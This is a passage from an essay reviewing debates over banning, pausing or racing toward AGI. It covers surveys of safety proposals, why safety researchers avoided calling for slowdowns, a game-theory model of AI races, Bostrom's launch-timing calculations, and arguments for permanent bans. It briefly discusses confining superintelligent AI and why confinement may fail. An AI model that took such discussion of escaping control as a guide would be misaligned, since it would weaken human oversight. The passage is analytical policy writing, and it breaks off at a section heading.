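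In 2014, Sotala and Yampolskiy had good reasons to doubt that governments would meet either condition. Most academics did not regard AGI as a serious threat. Goertzel and Pitt thought regulation might have to wait for an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made the prospect of AGI obvious to everyone. They thought AGI might then arrive before diplomats could finish a treaty. The economist James Miller warned that a country losing the AGI race might launch a nuclear attack to stop the winner.

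Yet they supported regulation, and some of the measures they counted as regulation were close to a ban. Yampolskiy himself had helped propose boards that would review AGI research and could restrict it, up to a complete ban. The judge Richard Posner wanted a federal board with the power to forbid projects that put human survival at undue risk. Grant Wilson proposed a treaty under which states would regulate or temporarily prohibit dangerous research once a body of experts found a reasonable level of concern. In today's terms, the survey dismissed abolition but allowed for pauses and conditional bans.

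The proposals that Sotala and Yampolskiy preferred had serious problems of their own:

| Proposal | How it would work | Main difficulty they saw | Their view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relinquishment | Governments outlaw AGI or restrict hardware | No precedent and no theoretical reason to expect success | Not viable |
| Regulation | Boards review research, and states sign treaties | Arms races, secret projects and the lack of a clear line around AGI | Worth supporting, but perhaps infeasible |
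| Confinement | Developers cut the AGI off from the outside world | It fails against a true superintelligence | A useful first defence |
| Oracle AI | The AGI only answers questions | Its owners will be tempted to let it act | A stepping stone |
| Value learning | The AGI works out what people want from what they do | It may be impossible to define or compute | The most reliable long-term approach, if it works |
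| Formal verification | The AGI proves that changes to its code preserve its goals | It may be impossible for something as vague as human values | Worth attempting |
| AGI Nanny | A slightly superhuman AGI stops people from building a stronger one for a fixed time | It needs precisely specified goals | Promising, but it may not work |

They recommended more research on technical designs that might prove impossible, but ruled out relinquishment because it seemed unlikely to work. They could have recommended research into how to verify a ban or persuade governments to accept one, as they did for value learning. It is particularly odd that they found the AGI Nanny, a pause enforced by a machine that nobody knew how to build, more promising than a ban enforced by governments.

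A more innocent explanation for the imbalance in space is that a survey can only cover what people have proposed, and by 2014 researchers had written a great deal about safe designs and very little about how a ban would work. Many of them had chosen the subject because they thought somebody would build AGI. The survey reflects that choice, and its conclusion gave newcomers little reason to question it.

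Safe designs also need more cooperation than this choice suggests. Sotala and Yampolskiy write that making some AGIs safe is not enough, and that people also need a way to make nearly all the others safe or stop them from doing serious harm. They add that confinement would solve the problem only if every successful AGI project adopted it, at least until safe AGIs existed. A developer who can break a ban by building an AGI in secret can also build one without the safety features. Yudkowsky called relinquishment impossible because it would need worldwide cooperation, but safety research needs much the same cooperation unless the first safe AGI can restrain all the others, as he hoped.

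## Why people who feared AI did not try to stop it, 2015 to 2022

AI safety grew quickly after 2015, much of it inside or close to the companies building the machines. OpenAI started in December 2015 with safety as part of its stated purpose. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that became the field's largest funder, gave OpenAI $30 million, and the foundation's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The foundation's note on the grant disclosed that two OpenAI researchers were technical advisers to the foundation and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to the sister of one of them. In 2021 a group of OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had funded safety research for years and invested in the AI company DeepMind, led Anthropic's first large funding round.

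Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog many people in AI safety read, made fun of this arrangement in August 2022. In a post that the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) released as audio, he imagined Exxon and Greenpeace as two halves of one "fossil fuel community" whose members all went to the same parties. Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. He pointed out that two of the biggest safety teams worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest companies trying to make AI more capable.

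Aircraft companies employ people to prevent crashes, which nobody finds odd, and Alexander guessed that staff at DeepMind and OpenAI saw their own work the same way. But he thought many people in AI safety believed that AI could end the world, that nobody yet knew how to align it, and that the best hope was to delay it until somebody did. One would not expect people with those beliefs to help build it.

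### The reasons people gave

Grace, the head of AI Impacts, summarises three reasons from Alexander's post for not trying to slow AI down:

- Criticism would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies, so reckless ones would get there first.
- A campaign would mainly slow the United States, and other countries would take the lead. An agreement with the whole world seemed very hard to get.
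- People in AI companies were friends and allies. They would see a campaign as a betrayal, and might stop taking safety seriously.

Alexander was reporting these views and didn't necessarily hold them. In September 2022 he said he had meant *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* as an overview of different opinions. People kept citing him as an authority against slowing down, so he wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 268*, "I'm not against it". *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* is good evidence of what people in the field were telling each other, but Alexander had not counted how many believed it.

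Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, described how public pressure could put careful companies at a disadvantage. It might lead to limits on computing for companies that say they are building AGI, which tend to be the ones with safety teams. A company that scoffs at AGI and says it is only making powerful tools could carry on with much the same work. This is a good objection to shaming and voluntary restraint, which have no effect on people who don't care. It is a weaker objection to a law limiting computing, which would bind both kinds of company, whatever they called their products.

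Shah also worried about compute overhang, and he preferred to spend his limited time on alignment. That was a sensible choice for someone with his skills, but it doesn't explain the whole field's choices, because its funders could have hired lawyers and lobbyists without taking anyone away from alignment.

Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, expected a campaign for regulation to fail because politicians, voters and businesses all like research that creates jobs and cures diseases. He thought such a campaign would also lead AI researchers to see safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". Yudkowsky similarly worried that spreading fear about AI would alienate the leading companies.

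Grace answers the first half of this by pointing to the many valuable technologies that people have held back. On the second half, she argues that most AI researchers don't want to destroy the world either, so a campaign for caution is in their interest too. She also objects to calling such a campaign a betrayal. Companies might punish people who campaign against them, but that practical risk doesn't make the campaign dishonourable. Only the companies' friends could betray them, and most people are not their friends, so somebody else could have run the campaign. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* has since made the related argument that the field may need a much broader base to get what it wants.

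Byrnes's prediction about the companies looks too pessimistic now that the heads of several have called for a slower pace. But slowing down would leave the companies in business, and he may still be right about how they would treat people who want to close them down.

The value of those friendships depends on whether they changed what the companies built. Grace was sceptical, arguing that if superhuman machines will pursue their own goals and destroy humanity, it matters little whether the person who switches them on is worried about safety. She added that the world is messier than this, and that she would still give up a lot to be present when decisions are made.

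### Grace's account of a subject people avoided

Grace's essay of December 2022 is the fullest first-hand account of how the field treated the option. In her parody of the conversation around her, people who think AI might kill everyone decide to prevent this by designing a godlike AI of perfect goodness. They give up after a decade and a half. When somebody then suggests stopping people from building the dangerous AI, they dismiss the idea as delusional because it would mean coordinating a lot of people.

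She complains that safety researchers took on enormous technical difficulties with enthusiasm but treated political difficulties as a reason to change the subject. She writes that if they had been as easily discouraged about alignment, Yudkowsky would have noticed the obstacles in 2005 and given up.

She defines slowing down broadly to include cutting the field's funding, moving researchers to safer projects, and halting a category of work until there is strong confidence that it is safe. She notes that such a halt could permanently end some systems. So the people she describes did not pursue mild measures or bans.

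Grace cautions that she has only a "one-person window" into a large community. She grants that people were thinking about related ideas, such as avoiding work that sped AI up, or coordinating a slowdown at some later stage, but she found no serious thought about actively slowing AI at the time. *An open letter to EA and AI safety on decelerating AI*, also written by an insider, makes a similar complaint about effective altruists and AI safety. In contrast, one effective altruist who favours faster development has complained that slowing AI has become almost a sacred cause among effective altruists. These complaints could both be right if opinion changed after 2022.

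In their writing, Yudkowsky, Byrnes, and Sotala and Yampolskiy all dismissed the idea of stopping AI. Nobody seems to have polled the field on the question from 2015 to 2022, so there are only impressions of how widespread this view was.

Grace also answers several arguments that Alexander's three reasons do not cover.

**The delay would be too short to matter.** Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Grace replies that a year is a lot, because it contains eight billion person-years, of which only a tiny share needs to be spent usefully, and because public opinion can change quickly, as it did about covid in February 2020. She also doubts that the delay would be limited to a year, since regulation and public distaste have often held technologies back for much longer. Her case for a short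 delay depends on people using the time. If only a few hundred people worked on alignment, a year's delay would add only a few hundred person-years of that work.

**Some people thought nobody could be convinced.** Grace offers evidence against this. The median machine-learning researcher in her survey put the chance that AI will destroy humanity at 5 to 10%. But of roughly a thousand researchers she wrote to in Asia, maybe a hundred answered, and people who worry about AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it. She also had no trouble discussing the danger with taxi drivers, a make-up artist or her therapist, but this is anecdotal, and strangers may just have been polite. She concedes that most people who worry about AI don't consider it the world's most pressing problem.

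Some people who feared AI did not try to stop it because they expected governments to regulate it badly. Grace thinks this matters less than people suppose, because officials who don't understand an industry routinely slow it down by accident. She is probably right about slowing a whole field, but a ban that still allowed current products would require much more skill.

Some of Grace's readers doubted that governments would act at all, pointing out that they still paid for experiments that make viruses more dangerous, even after a pandemic. Others replied that the United States had just cut off China's supply of advanced AI chips, at considerable cost. The chip controls show that a government can take AI seriously, but they are weak evidence that a government would limit its own AI development, because they were meant to hold back a rival.

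**AI would protect people from other dangers.** Nick Beckstead, who worked for Open Philanthropy, argued in 2015 that advanced AI might reduce other catastrophic risks, so getting it sooner would shorten the world's exposure to them. He used survey answers about the size of various risks and found that speeding up AI could easily make the world safer overall. His argument is close to Good's from 1965, and both work only if the AI itself is fairly safe. Grace had not heard this argument recently.

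She was less sure about the claim that fast progress is itself safer, for example because researchers learn most from systems that are nearly dangerous. She found this plausible but knew of no decisive analysis either way.

### When it pays to race

The fear that another country would lead is the hardest of these arguments to dismiss, and Grace examines it with a simple game. Two sides each decide whether to build a powerful AI. Building costs 1. If only one side builds and all goes well, it takes 10 from the other. If anybody builds, there is a probability *p* of a disaster that costs each side 10. Call the sides A and B. A's expected payoffs are:

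| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 0 | −10 |
| A builds | 9 − 20*p* | −1 − 10*p* |

If A builds alone, it pays 1, gains 10 with probability 1 − *p*, and loses 10 with probability *p*:

−1 + 10(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 9 − 20*p*.

If both build, neither takes anything from the other, so A loses 1 and bears the risk of disaster. If only B builds, A loses 10, either to B or to the disaster.

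If A expects B to refrain, building is worthwhile only if 9 − 20*p* is more than 0, which means *p* must be below 0.45. If A expects B to build, building is worthwhile only if −1 − 10*p* is more than −10, which means *p* must be below 0.9.

When *p* is below 0.45, this is an ordinary arms race. Each side does better by building, regardless of what the other does, though both would be better off if neither built. When *p* is above 0.9, neither side has a reason to build. Between 0.45 and 0.9, each side does best by copying the other, so restraint and racing are both stable. Grace's example uses a *p* of 0.5, where building alone is worth −1, building when the other side also builds is worth −6, and not building when the other side does is worth −10.

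Restraint can be fragile even when it is stable. If A is unsure what B will do, A should build whenever it thinks the chance that B will build is above 2 − 0.9/*p*. When *p* is 0.5, this threshold is only 20%, so a mild suspicion is enough to start a race. When *p* is 0.75, the threshold is 80%.

Anyone who took both Grace's survey and her game at face value would race, because the median researcher in the survey put the risk at 5 to 10%, and at 7% building alone is worth 7.6 in the game. She warns that she made up the game's numbers and that extinction would be a loss far more than ten times the cost of building an AI. If the disaster is a loss of 100 for each side, building alone is worthwhile only when *p* is below about 0.08, and if the loss is 1,000, only when *p* is below 0.01.

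But the threshold for matching a builder stays at 0.9 however bad the disaster would be. Under the model's assumptions, a second builder adds no danger, so A cannot make itself safer by dropping out. A worse disaster would make it easier for both sides to keep to a halt, but would give neither a reason to leave a race that has already begun.

The game leaves out a lot. The winner gains only what the loser loses, but a safe AI might make both sides richer, which would be another reason to build. It has only two players, who move once and can't talk to or watch each other. Its most important omission may be disagreement about *p*. If B thinks the risk is 5% and A thinks it is 50%, B will build regardless, and A will then do best by building too.

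Grace also built a spreadsheet in which each side divides its effort between speed and safety. In one example, unaligned AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts everything into speed. A side that puts everything into safety gives up its 50% chance of finishing first, but half of its safety work also benefits the rival. Putting everything into safety is still its best choice, because making the likely winner much safer is worth more than a chance of winning with a less safe system. Grace says the result is sensitive to the numbers. The example supports not racing more than it supports a ban, since the best strategy in it is to do safety research and share it, which the field was already trying to do.

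She also argues that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down. She thinks people in the field rarely considered this because they assumed they could influence only the American government.

Alexander has since argued that the race with China is a poor reason to oppose safety rules. According to Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he estimates that the United States has about a tenfold advantage in computing power and that safety rules would add no more than 1 or 2% to training costs. If those figures are right, the rules would barely reduce the American lead, but the figures do not show that the lead would survive if the United States alone halted development.

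### The motives Grace suspected

Grace did not think these arguments fully explained the lack of interest. She suspected that people also had motives they were less likely to defend in public.

One reason was that some people hoped to live to see the benefits. Someone who expects AI to end ageing may prefer to gamble that AI built soon will be safe, rather than die during a delay. This can be a respectable argument on the person-affecting view that Bostrom considered, though everyone else would have to share the gamble. Grace thinks the choice may be less stark, because narrower AI systems could do a lot for medicine.

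Another reason was a dislike of Luddism, since people who are grateful for what technology has done can find it painful to side with its opponents. Grace replies that refusing a technology that will probably kill everyone is about as Luddite as refusing radioactive toothpaste.

She also thought that "slowing down AI" made people picture sabotage or terrorism, so they quickly dropped the idea. Most of the options are much duller, such as moving investment to safer research or persuading companies to agree on when they would pause. Alexander evidently expected the same reaction, because he ruled out anything violent or illegal almost as soon as he raised the idea of hostility to AI companies.

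Finally, she agreed with another writer that there had been a "quasi-taboo" on the topic. This claim is hard to check, because people who avoid a subject leave little record of doing so. She also says the taboo itself needs explaining. Friendship with AI researchers is an obvious possible explanation, since she had noticed that people dislike getting in the way of somebody else's project.

Grace acknowledges that all of this is guesswork from conversations. She also suspects that people in the field treat any temporary delay as worthless, but calls this "very possibly an unfair diagnosis". Even if she is right about the motives, the arguments could still be sound. Her suspicions are more useful for explaining why clever people accepted those arguments with so little checking.

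### Explanations from outside

Critics of AI safety have put more weight on money and ideology. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), describe a community that sustains itself through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. Its members take its ideas into companies, universities and government. On this account, a newcomer could learn from the same few sources that AI was the most important problem, that alignment was the way to work on it, and that an AI company was a good place to do so.

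This fits what Alexander and Grace saw, and anyone can inspect the forums and grants. But the study describes how a community forms its beliefs, and it doesn't measure whether people who took the money were more likely to reject a slowdown. The timing also suggests that money wasn't the original cause, because Yudkowsky had dismissed bans by 2008, when the field was tiny and poor. Funding from the industry's friends can at most have helped the belief last. It didn't guarantee the belief either, since Grace published her essay at AI Impacts, which had grants from Open Philanthropy.

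In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Émile Torres argue that the wish to build AGI comes from a family of ideologies that includes transhumanism (the belief that people should use technology to go beyond human limits), effective altruism, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future. They trace these ideologies to twentieth-century eugenics and say that people who hold them rarely ask whether anyone should build AGI at all. James Hughes, the critic of Joy's proposals, and Eli Sennesh had replied to an earlier form of the argument in 2023, calling it a conspiracy theory and defending a left-wing tradition of futurism.

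Part of the charge has support from inside. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a response to Alexander's post, argues that safety researchers and AI developers get on so well because both want a technological utopia built mainly with AGI, and they disagree mostly about how hard alignment will be. Its author compares safety researchers to environmentalists who want cleaner coal, and wishes more people would pursue long lives or space travel without AGI, as advocates of solar and nuclear power pursue energy without fossil fuels. The post is based on an informed impression rather than a survey. But *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* quotes both Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Alexander predicting disaster or decline if nobody ever builds AGI, as one would expect if the two groups share a vision of the future.

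The eugenic ancestry does less to explain why people rejected a slowdown. An idea can have ugly origins and still be true, and the ideologies in the bundle have different implications for delay. Longtermism, at least as Bostrom applied it in 2003, is a reason to oppose a permanent ban but hardly a reason to oppose a pause. The transhumanist hope of escaping one's own death does give people a reason to oppose delay, and this was the motive Grace had noticed among people she knew. But that hope doesn't determine whether someone opposes a ban, because Yudkowsky was a transhumanist when he dismissed bans and still wanted a transformed future when he began to call for a ban.

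## Arguments that a ban should be permanent, and the cost of going without, 2021 to 2026

Yudkowsky now wants a ban, but probably not a permanent one. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that Yudkowsky and his co-author Soares propose halting work on superintelligence through a treaty with no end date, yet both seem to want people to build it eventually, after a very long delay. They want to stop because nobody knows how to align such a machine, and that reason would no longer apply if somebody found out how.

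To justify a permanent ban, abolitionists need reasons that would always hold. For example, conscious machines might suffer, or people might lose control of their lives to obedient machines. Abolitionists could also argue that nobody will ever solve alignment.

### Machines that might suffer

On 30 June 2021 the neuroscientist Erik Hoel published an essay, "We need a Butlerian Jihad against AI". He wanted people to reject AI research whatever its benefits, as they would the creation of human-animal hybrids. He thought arguments about risk would persuade few people, because anyone can answer a story about killer robots with a story about utopia. He objected to strong AI in itself, meaning a machine with a general and possibly conscious mind, partly because its owners would in effect be keeping a slave.

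A taboo like this doesn't require anybody to estimate the chance of extinction. Solving alignment wouldn't weaken it either, because a perfectly obedient machine would still be a slave. But it is hard to decide which machines the taboo covers. Hoel wanted companies to show that an AI was "specialised in some fundamental way" and not conscious in the way people are. The science fiction writer Jetse de Vries replied the next month, in *A Proposal to ban AI research as "A Sound of Thunder"* (2021), that the only way to find out is to build the machine and test it. If it turned out to be conscious, its makers would have to decide whether to kill it.

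De Vries is right that nobody has a reliable test for consciousness, but checking whether a system is specialised is much easier. His main example of what people would lose under a ban is the self-driving car, which he thought could save 135,000 lives a year by preventing a tenth of road deaths. A driving program is specialised, so it would pass that part of Hoel's test, but today's leading chatbots would fail it because the same system can draft a contract and prove a theorem. In 2021 Hoel's rule seemed to concern future machines, but it would now ban products people use every day.

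The same year, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger made a more limited proposal, a global moratorium until at least 2050 on research that risks creating artificial consciousness (Klotz, *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, 2026). He feared a "second explosion of negative phenomenology", meaning a vast increase in suffering like the one that came with the evolution of animals. Developers could easily copy a badly designed mind that suffers millions of times.

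Metzinger's reason for a moratorium would still apply if alignment were solved. It would no longer apply if a good theory of consciousness let scientists tell which machines can feel, because developers could then build only those that can't. Until then, a cautious person would want to extend the moratorium beyond 2050. Some safety measures may also make the problem worse. De Vries cites the neuroscientist Ryota Kanai, who wants machines to report on their own internal states so that people can hold them to account, but De Vries notes that this kind of self-knowledge is one of the main functions of consciousness.

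A ban would also prevent machines that enjoy their lives from existing. De Vries imagines perhaps billions of them, cleaning the oceans or crewing starships, and thinks they would justify some early failures, much as parents accept the risk of having a terminally ill child. Klotz also compares developers to parents, but concludes that developers must first ask whether their creations could live good lives.

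On the person-affecting view, the machines that would suffer are a reason not to build, and the ones that would be happy don't count in favor of building. If possible lives do count, people would need some idea of how many machines would be happy. De Vries hoped that ethics institutes, including Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (which closed in 2024), would keep the suffering to a minimum.

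### Whether anyone can guarantee control

Roman Yampolskiy, who co-wrote the 2015 survey that rejected relinquishment, now argues that people cannot control a superintelligence permanently. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, broke down the reasoning he gave in an interview on Lex Fridman's podcast. Slightly simplified, it goes:

1. AI systems will keep improving, and will eventually modify themselves while dealing with hostile people.
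2. Guaranteeing their safety for good is like writing the most complex program ever without a single bug, and keeping it that way for a century or more.
3. Nobody has ever managed this with a complex program.
4. Mathematical proofs about software never give complete certainty, especially if a program can rewrite itself and store parts of its code elsewhere.
5. An existential catastrophe leaves no second chance.

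Yampolskiy compares permanent safety to a perpetual motion machine, but catastrophe may be unlikely even if nobody can guarantee safety. A 1% risk every year adds up to about 63% over a century, but if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total never exceeds about 2%. The argument therefore works only if the yearly risk stays high, perhaps because the machines keep getting more powerful, and if the bugs are the kind that kill everyone.

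If Yampolskiy is right, nobody could ever meet a condition such as proof of safety, so a conditional ban would stay in place. If he is wrong, governments could lift the ban once the condition was met. His argument therefore supports setting a demanding condition, but gives little reason to prefer abolition.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of machine learning, told the same podcast that people would find countermeasures as the dangers appeared. He expects personal AI assistants to block manipulation by other AIs, as spam filters do with junk mail. Koçak and colleagues used language models to compare the two men's arguments. They found that both men regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current technology. The men disagree mainly about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from a failure. Events could change either man's mind about these questions, which is another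 reason to prefer a ban that can be lifted if the evidence changes.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, subtitled *A Climb to Armageddon?*, argue that if failure is certain, safety work may be harmful. They imagine watching a rock climber who is sure to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would only let her fall from higher up, so a friend should refuse. The argument applies to AI if four assumptions are true:

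- A failure will certainly happen. The authors define this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the world will be.
- Safety work means that AI will be more powerful when it first fails.
- People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

The argument can still hold if there is some doubt about the first assumption. Suppose that without safety work, a failure would kill 10,000 people and end AI development. With safety work, the only possible failure would kill all eight billion people. Safety work would then reduce expected deaths only if it brought the chance of failure below one in 800,000.

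The authors doubt that safety work could become that reliable. They argue that it depends on fallible programmers and regulators, and that near-perfect safety requires fine control, whereas anything powerful can do damage by acting at random. Even if safety and danger grew at the same rate, a brief lapse could be disastrous. These are plausible reasons to worry, but they are supported by comparisons to darts and superheroes rather than by measurements.

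The second assumption is more doubtful. A climber who breaks her ankle at four feet stops climbing, but developers might carry on after 10,000 deaths, and the world would then suffer both the small failure and the large one. The paper discusses a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to attack a village first and will destroy a town and a city whatever anyone does. It accepts that people should save the village, even though this makes his first attack a bigger one.

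The argument therefore works only if an early failure would lead people to stop or at least change course. Anyone who accepts it should also prefer to persuade people to do so before a failure happens. The paper mentions bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible implications but does not argue for them.

### What people could lose to obedient machines

Butler and Herbert both described people losing control of their lives without any machine rebelling. Suppose a minister decides yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, and an aligned machine does so 99% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the machine is right in about eleven out of twelve disagreements. A conscientious minister would soon stop overruling it and would eventually lose the ability to judge when to, so the machine would be making every decision while the minister remained formally in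 charge.

Better alignment would not solve this problem, and might make it develop faster by making the machine more trustworthy. This is probably the best lasting reason for a ban. But people already defer to doctors and pilots without feeling that they have lost something, and a machine can also give people more control over their lives, for example by helping a paralysed person work. A permanent ban would itself take a choice away from every later generation.

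People could also restrict what machines do without abolishing them. Soon after the 2023 open letter, Compact's *We Must Declare Jihad Against A.I.* called for an indefinite ban on advanced AI and a permanent ban on using it in several industries. It appealed to both socialists and conservatives, and was concerned with jobs as well as survival. Weizenbaum had also wanted limits on use. Such limits could protect a minister's job or a judge's, but governments that adopted them would worry about losing ground to countries that didn't.

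More evidence may not settle this disagreement. Koçak and colleagues found that values and definitions played a much larger part in arguments about human relationships with AI than in arguments about extinction. In one comparison, both sides accepted that an artificial companion made people less lonely but disagreed about whether that kind of companionship was worth having.

Klotz asks whether general intelligence is worth having, even in an aligned machine. He judges it by how long the species that have it survive. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, and horseshoe crabs for more than 450 million. In mass extinctions, small animals with flexible diets tended to survive, and there is no sign that clever ones did better. Larger-brained mammals are at greater risk of extinction because they breed slowly. Klotz also thinks intelligence is the only survival strategy that threatens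 the species that has it, because knowledge that can cure a disease can also create one. An aligned AGI would have the same problem if its power to change the world exceeded its ability to predict the results.

Klotz's comparison is unfair to humans. Horseshoe crabs are a group of many species, most of them extinct, while *Homo sapiens* is a single young species whose ancestry goes back just as far. Intelligence may not be uniquely dangerous either. Cyanobacteria, another of Klotz's long-lived examples, filled the air with oxygen, which probably poisoned much of the other life on Earth. Most people also want more from intelligence than the long survival of their species.

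Klotz accepts that survival is not the only measure of success and that intelligence might prevent an extinction, for instance by deflecting an asteroid. He says his argument does not justify prohibiting AGI. He wants its developers to bear the burden of proof, which the Statement on Superintelligence also demands.

### The years of life a ban could cost

About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could cure the diseases that kill most of them, reverse ageing, create great abundance, and help prevent wars and engineered plagues. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, for whom a dangerous operation may be safer than no operation. He prefers this analogy to Russian roulette, which other writers have used to describe building a superintelligence.

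His 2026 paper counts only the interests of people who are already alive. He assumes they have an average of 40 years left. If a superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, they could expect to live for about another 1,400 years. Suppose that launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately. Launching then increases life expectancy if

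(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means *x* must be below about 97%. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33%. If it also made life twice as good, the figure would be 67%.

The 97% is a break-even point, and Bostrom does not recommend accepting that risk. Taking it would mean a 97% chance of dying today in exchange for a 3% chance of living for many centuries. Few people would take that bet, and the break-even risk falls if the model allows for their reluctance. If people valued a lifespan by its square root, so that living four times as long was only twice as good, it would be about 83%. If they valued each year 3% less than the one before, it would be about 44%. Bostrom uses this discount rate and a milder aversion to gambling in his later models.

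He also considers waiting for the machines to become safer. The table gives some of the best delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The first answer in each cell is calculated with every year counted equally, and the second with future years discounted by 3% a year.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now / launch now | Launch now / never | Launch now / never |
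| 1% | Launch now / launch now | Launch now / 29 years | 14 years / 76 years |
| 10% | 8 months / 2.6 years | 9.4 years / 11.3 years | 13.8 years / 15.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years / 2.6 years | 3.9 years / 3.9 years | 4.6 years / 4.6 years |

Waiting is costly in this model because one person in forty dies each year. Without discounting, people should keep waiting only while the risk is above

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

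where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *r* is the continuous rate at which the risk falls. If the risk falls by 10% a year, this comes to about 19%. The model would therefore have people launch while there was still nearly a one-in-five chance that everyone would die.

Bostrom thinks safety research will go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully. This plan works only if developers can contain the system during the pause, which cannot be assumed after the Hugging Face break-in.

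### Who would have to wait

The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from a launch, and many of them have less time to wait. Life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years shorter in the poorest countries than in the richest. Bostrom therefore thinks they should generally want an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable. A permanent ban would deny a dying patient a possible cure in order to protect people who expect to live for decades, which should trouble anyone who gives priority to the worst-off.

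But launching a superintelligence would also impose a risk on people who had not agreed to it. Bostrom's heart patient chooses the operation and is the only one who can die from it. A superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including a healthy ten-year-old whose parents would rather wait. Either choice would sacrifice some people's interests to those of others, so the unfairness of a ban is not enough to justify a launch.

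The poor might also face the risk without getting the benefits. If only one person in ten received the treatments for ageing, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the break-even risk would still be 77%. But the other nine in ten would live no longer than before, so any risk would be a loss for them unless their lives improved in some other way. Bostrom's averages are therefore a good reason to launch only if nearly everyone gets the treatments.

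### Future generations and narrower AI

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's single-minded focus on people alive today very uncharacteristic. Bostrom had argued in "Astronomical Waste" that even a very long delay is worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. In the new paper, Bostrom says that he left this perspective for later work and that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

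Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the danger of launching AGI against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. Humanity should keep waiting as long as another year of safety work removes more risk than that year adds. Suppose that launching now has a 10% chance of causing extinction, that this risk falls by a tenth each year, and that other dangers have a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year. Humanity should wait about 22 years, until the risk from launching is just under 1%. Under Bostrom's basic model, the same figures imply that people should launch immediately, since 10% is below his 19% threshold.

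Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish actors would accept more risk than humanity should. A government of elderly people acting in its own interest could therefore reasonably take a risk that is reckless for everyone else.

A permanent ban would leave humanity exposed to the other dangers it faces. If those dangers had a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, they would probably do so within a thousand years. An abolitionist has to show either that people could reduce those dangers without a superintelligence or that building one would always be more dangerous. Bostrom also worries that a pause could become permanent by accident, because each time the launch date arrived, the people in charge might be healthy enough to prefer waiting a little longer.

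Narrower AI could greatly reduce what people lose by waiting. If specialised systems, or ordinary medical research, extended the average remaining lifespan from 40 years to 350, the break-even risk in the simple choice between launching now and never launching would still be 75%. But people would have much more time to make the machine safe. With the risk falling by 10% a year, they should wait until it was about 2%, instead of 19%. Starting from a risk of 50%, they would wait about 31 years instead of nine.

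Bostrom gives a similar example. If people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for a safer launch would carry a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years does today. He thinks such a breakthrough is more likely if AGI is still several decades away, partly because new treatments take years to test and distribute.

Better medicine is therefore mainly an argument for a longer pause. Permanent abolition would deprive people of extra years of life unless they could get all of those years without a superintelligence. A ban on superintelligence alone would let researchers keep using specialised AI to look for treatments. A ban on all machine learning would stop that work too, so its supporters would have to accept many more deaths from disease.

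## What people would need to do the machines' work today

How much work people would have to take over depends on the scope of the ban. A ban on superintelligence alone would leave today's tools in place, so people would have no work to take over. Wider bans would remove tools that people use every day.

| What the ban covers | Work that people would have to take back | What they could use instead |
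|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | None | Today's tools |
| Language models, the systems behind chatbots | Drafting, translation, customer service and a good deal of programming | More staff, with ordinary software |
| All machine learning | Also spam filtering, fraud checks, speech recognition and some reading of medical scans | Hand-written rules and human checkers |
| All computing | Also card payments, logistics, phone networks and weather forecasts | Cash, paper records and clerks, and for some tasks nothing |

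Until a few years ago, people did most of the work that language models do now, and many still know how. A ban on all computing would be far harder to cope with. If a country makes 100 million electronic payments a day and a clerk can enter 500 a day in a ledger, it would need 200,000 clerks. That would be expensive but possible, and the number would fall if people went back to cash. Shops and warehouses could keep card indexes, as they once did, though they would probably stock fewer things and run out more often.

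This kind of substitution fails in weather forecasting. In 1922 the British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson imagined 64,000 human computers in a large hall, calculating the world's weather as fast as it happened. He had tried the method himself on six hours of European weather, but the arithmetic took him weeks and the answer was badly wrong.

Modern weather forecasts need far more arithmetic than Richardson's hall could have done. The fastest supercomputer of 2012 did about 10^16 operations a second. All eight billion people alive, working at the pace of de Prony's adders (about 1,000 sums a day), would need more than three years to match one second of that machine's work. Forecasters would have to return to the charts and rules of thumb they used before computers, and could predict the weather only a day or two ahead.

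### An estimate for one programming job

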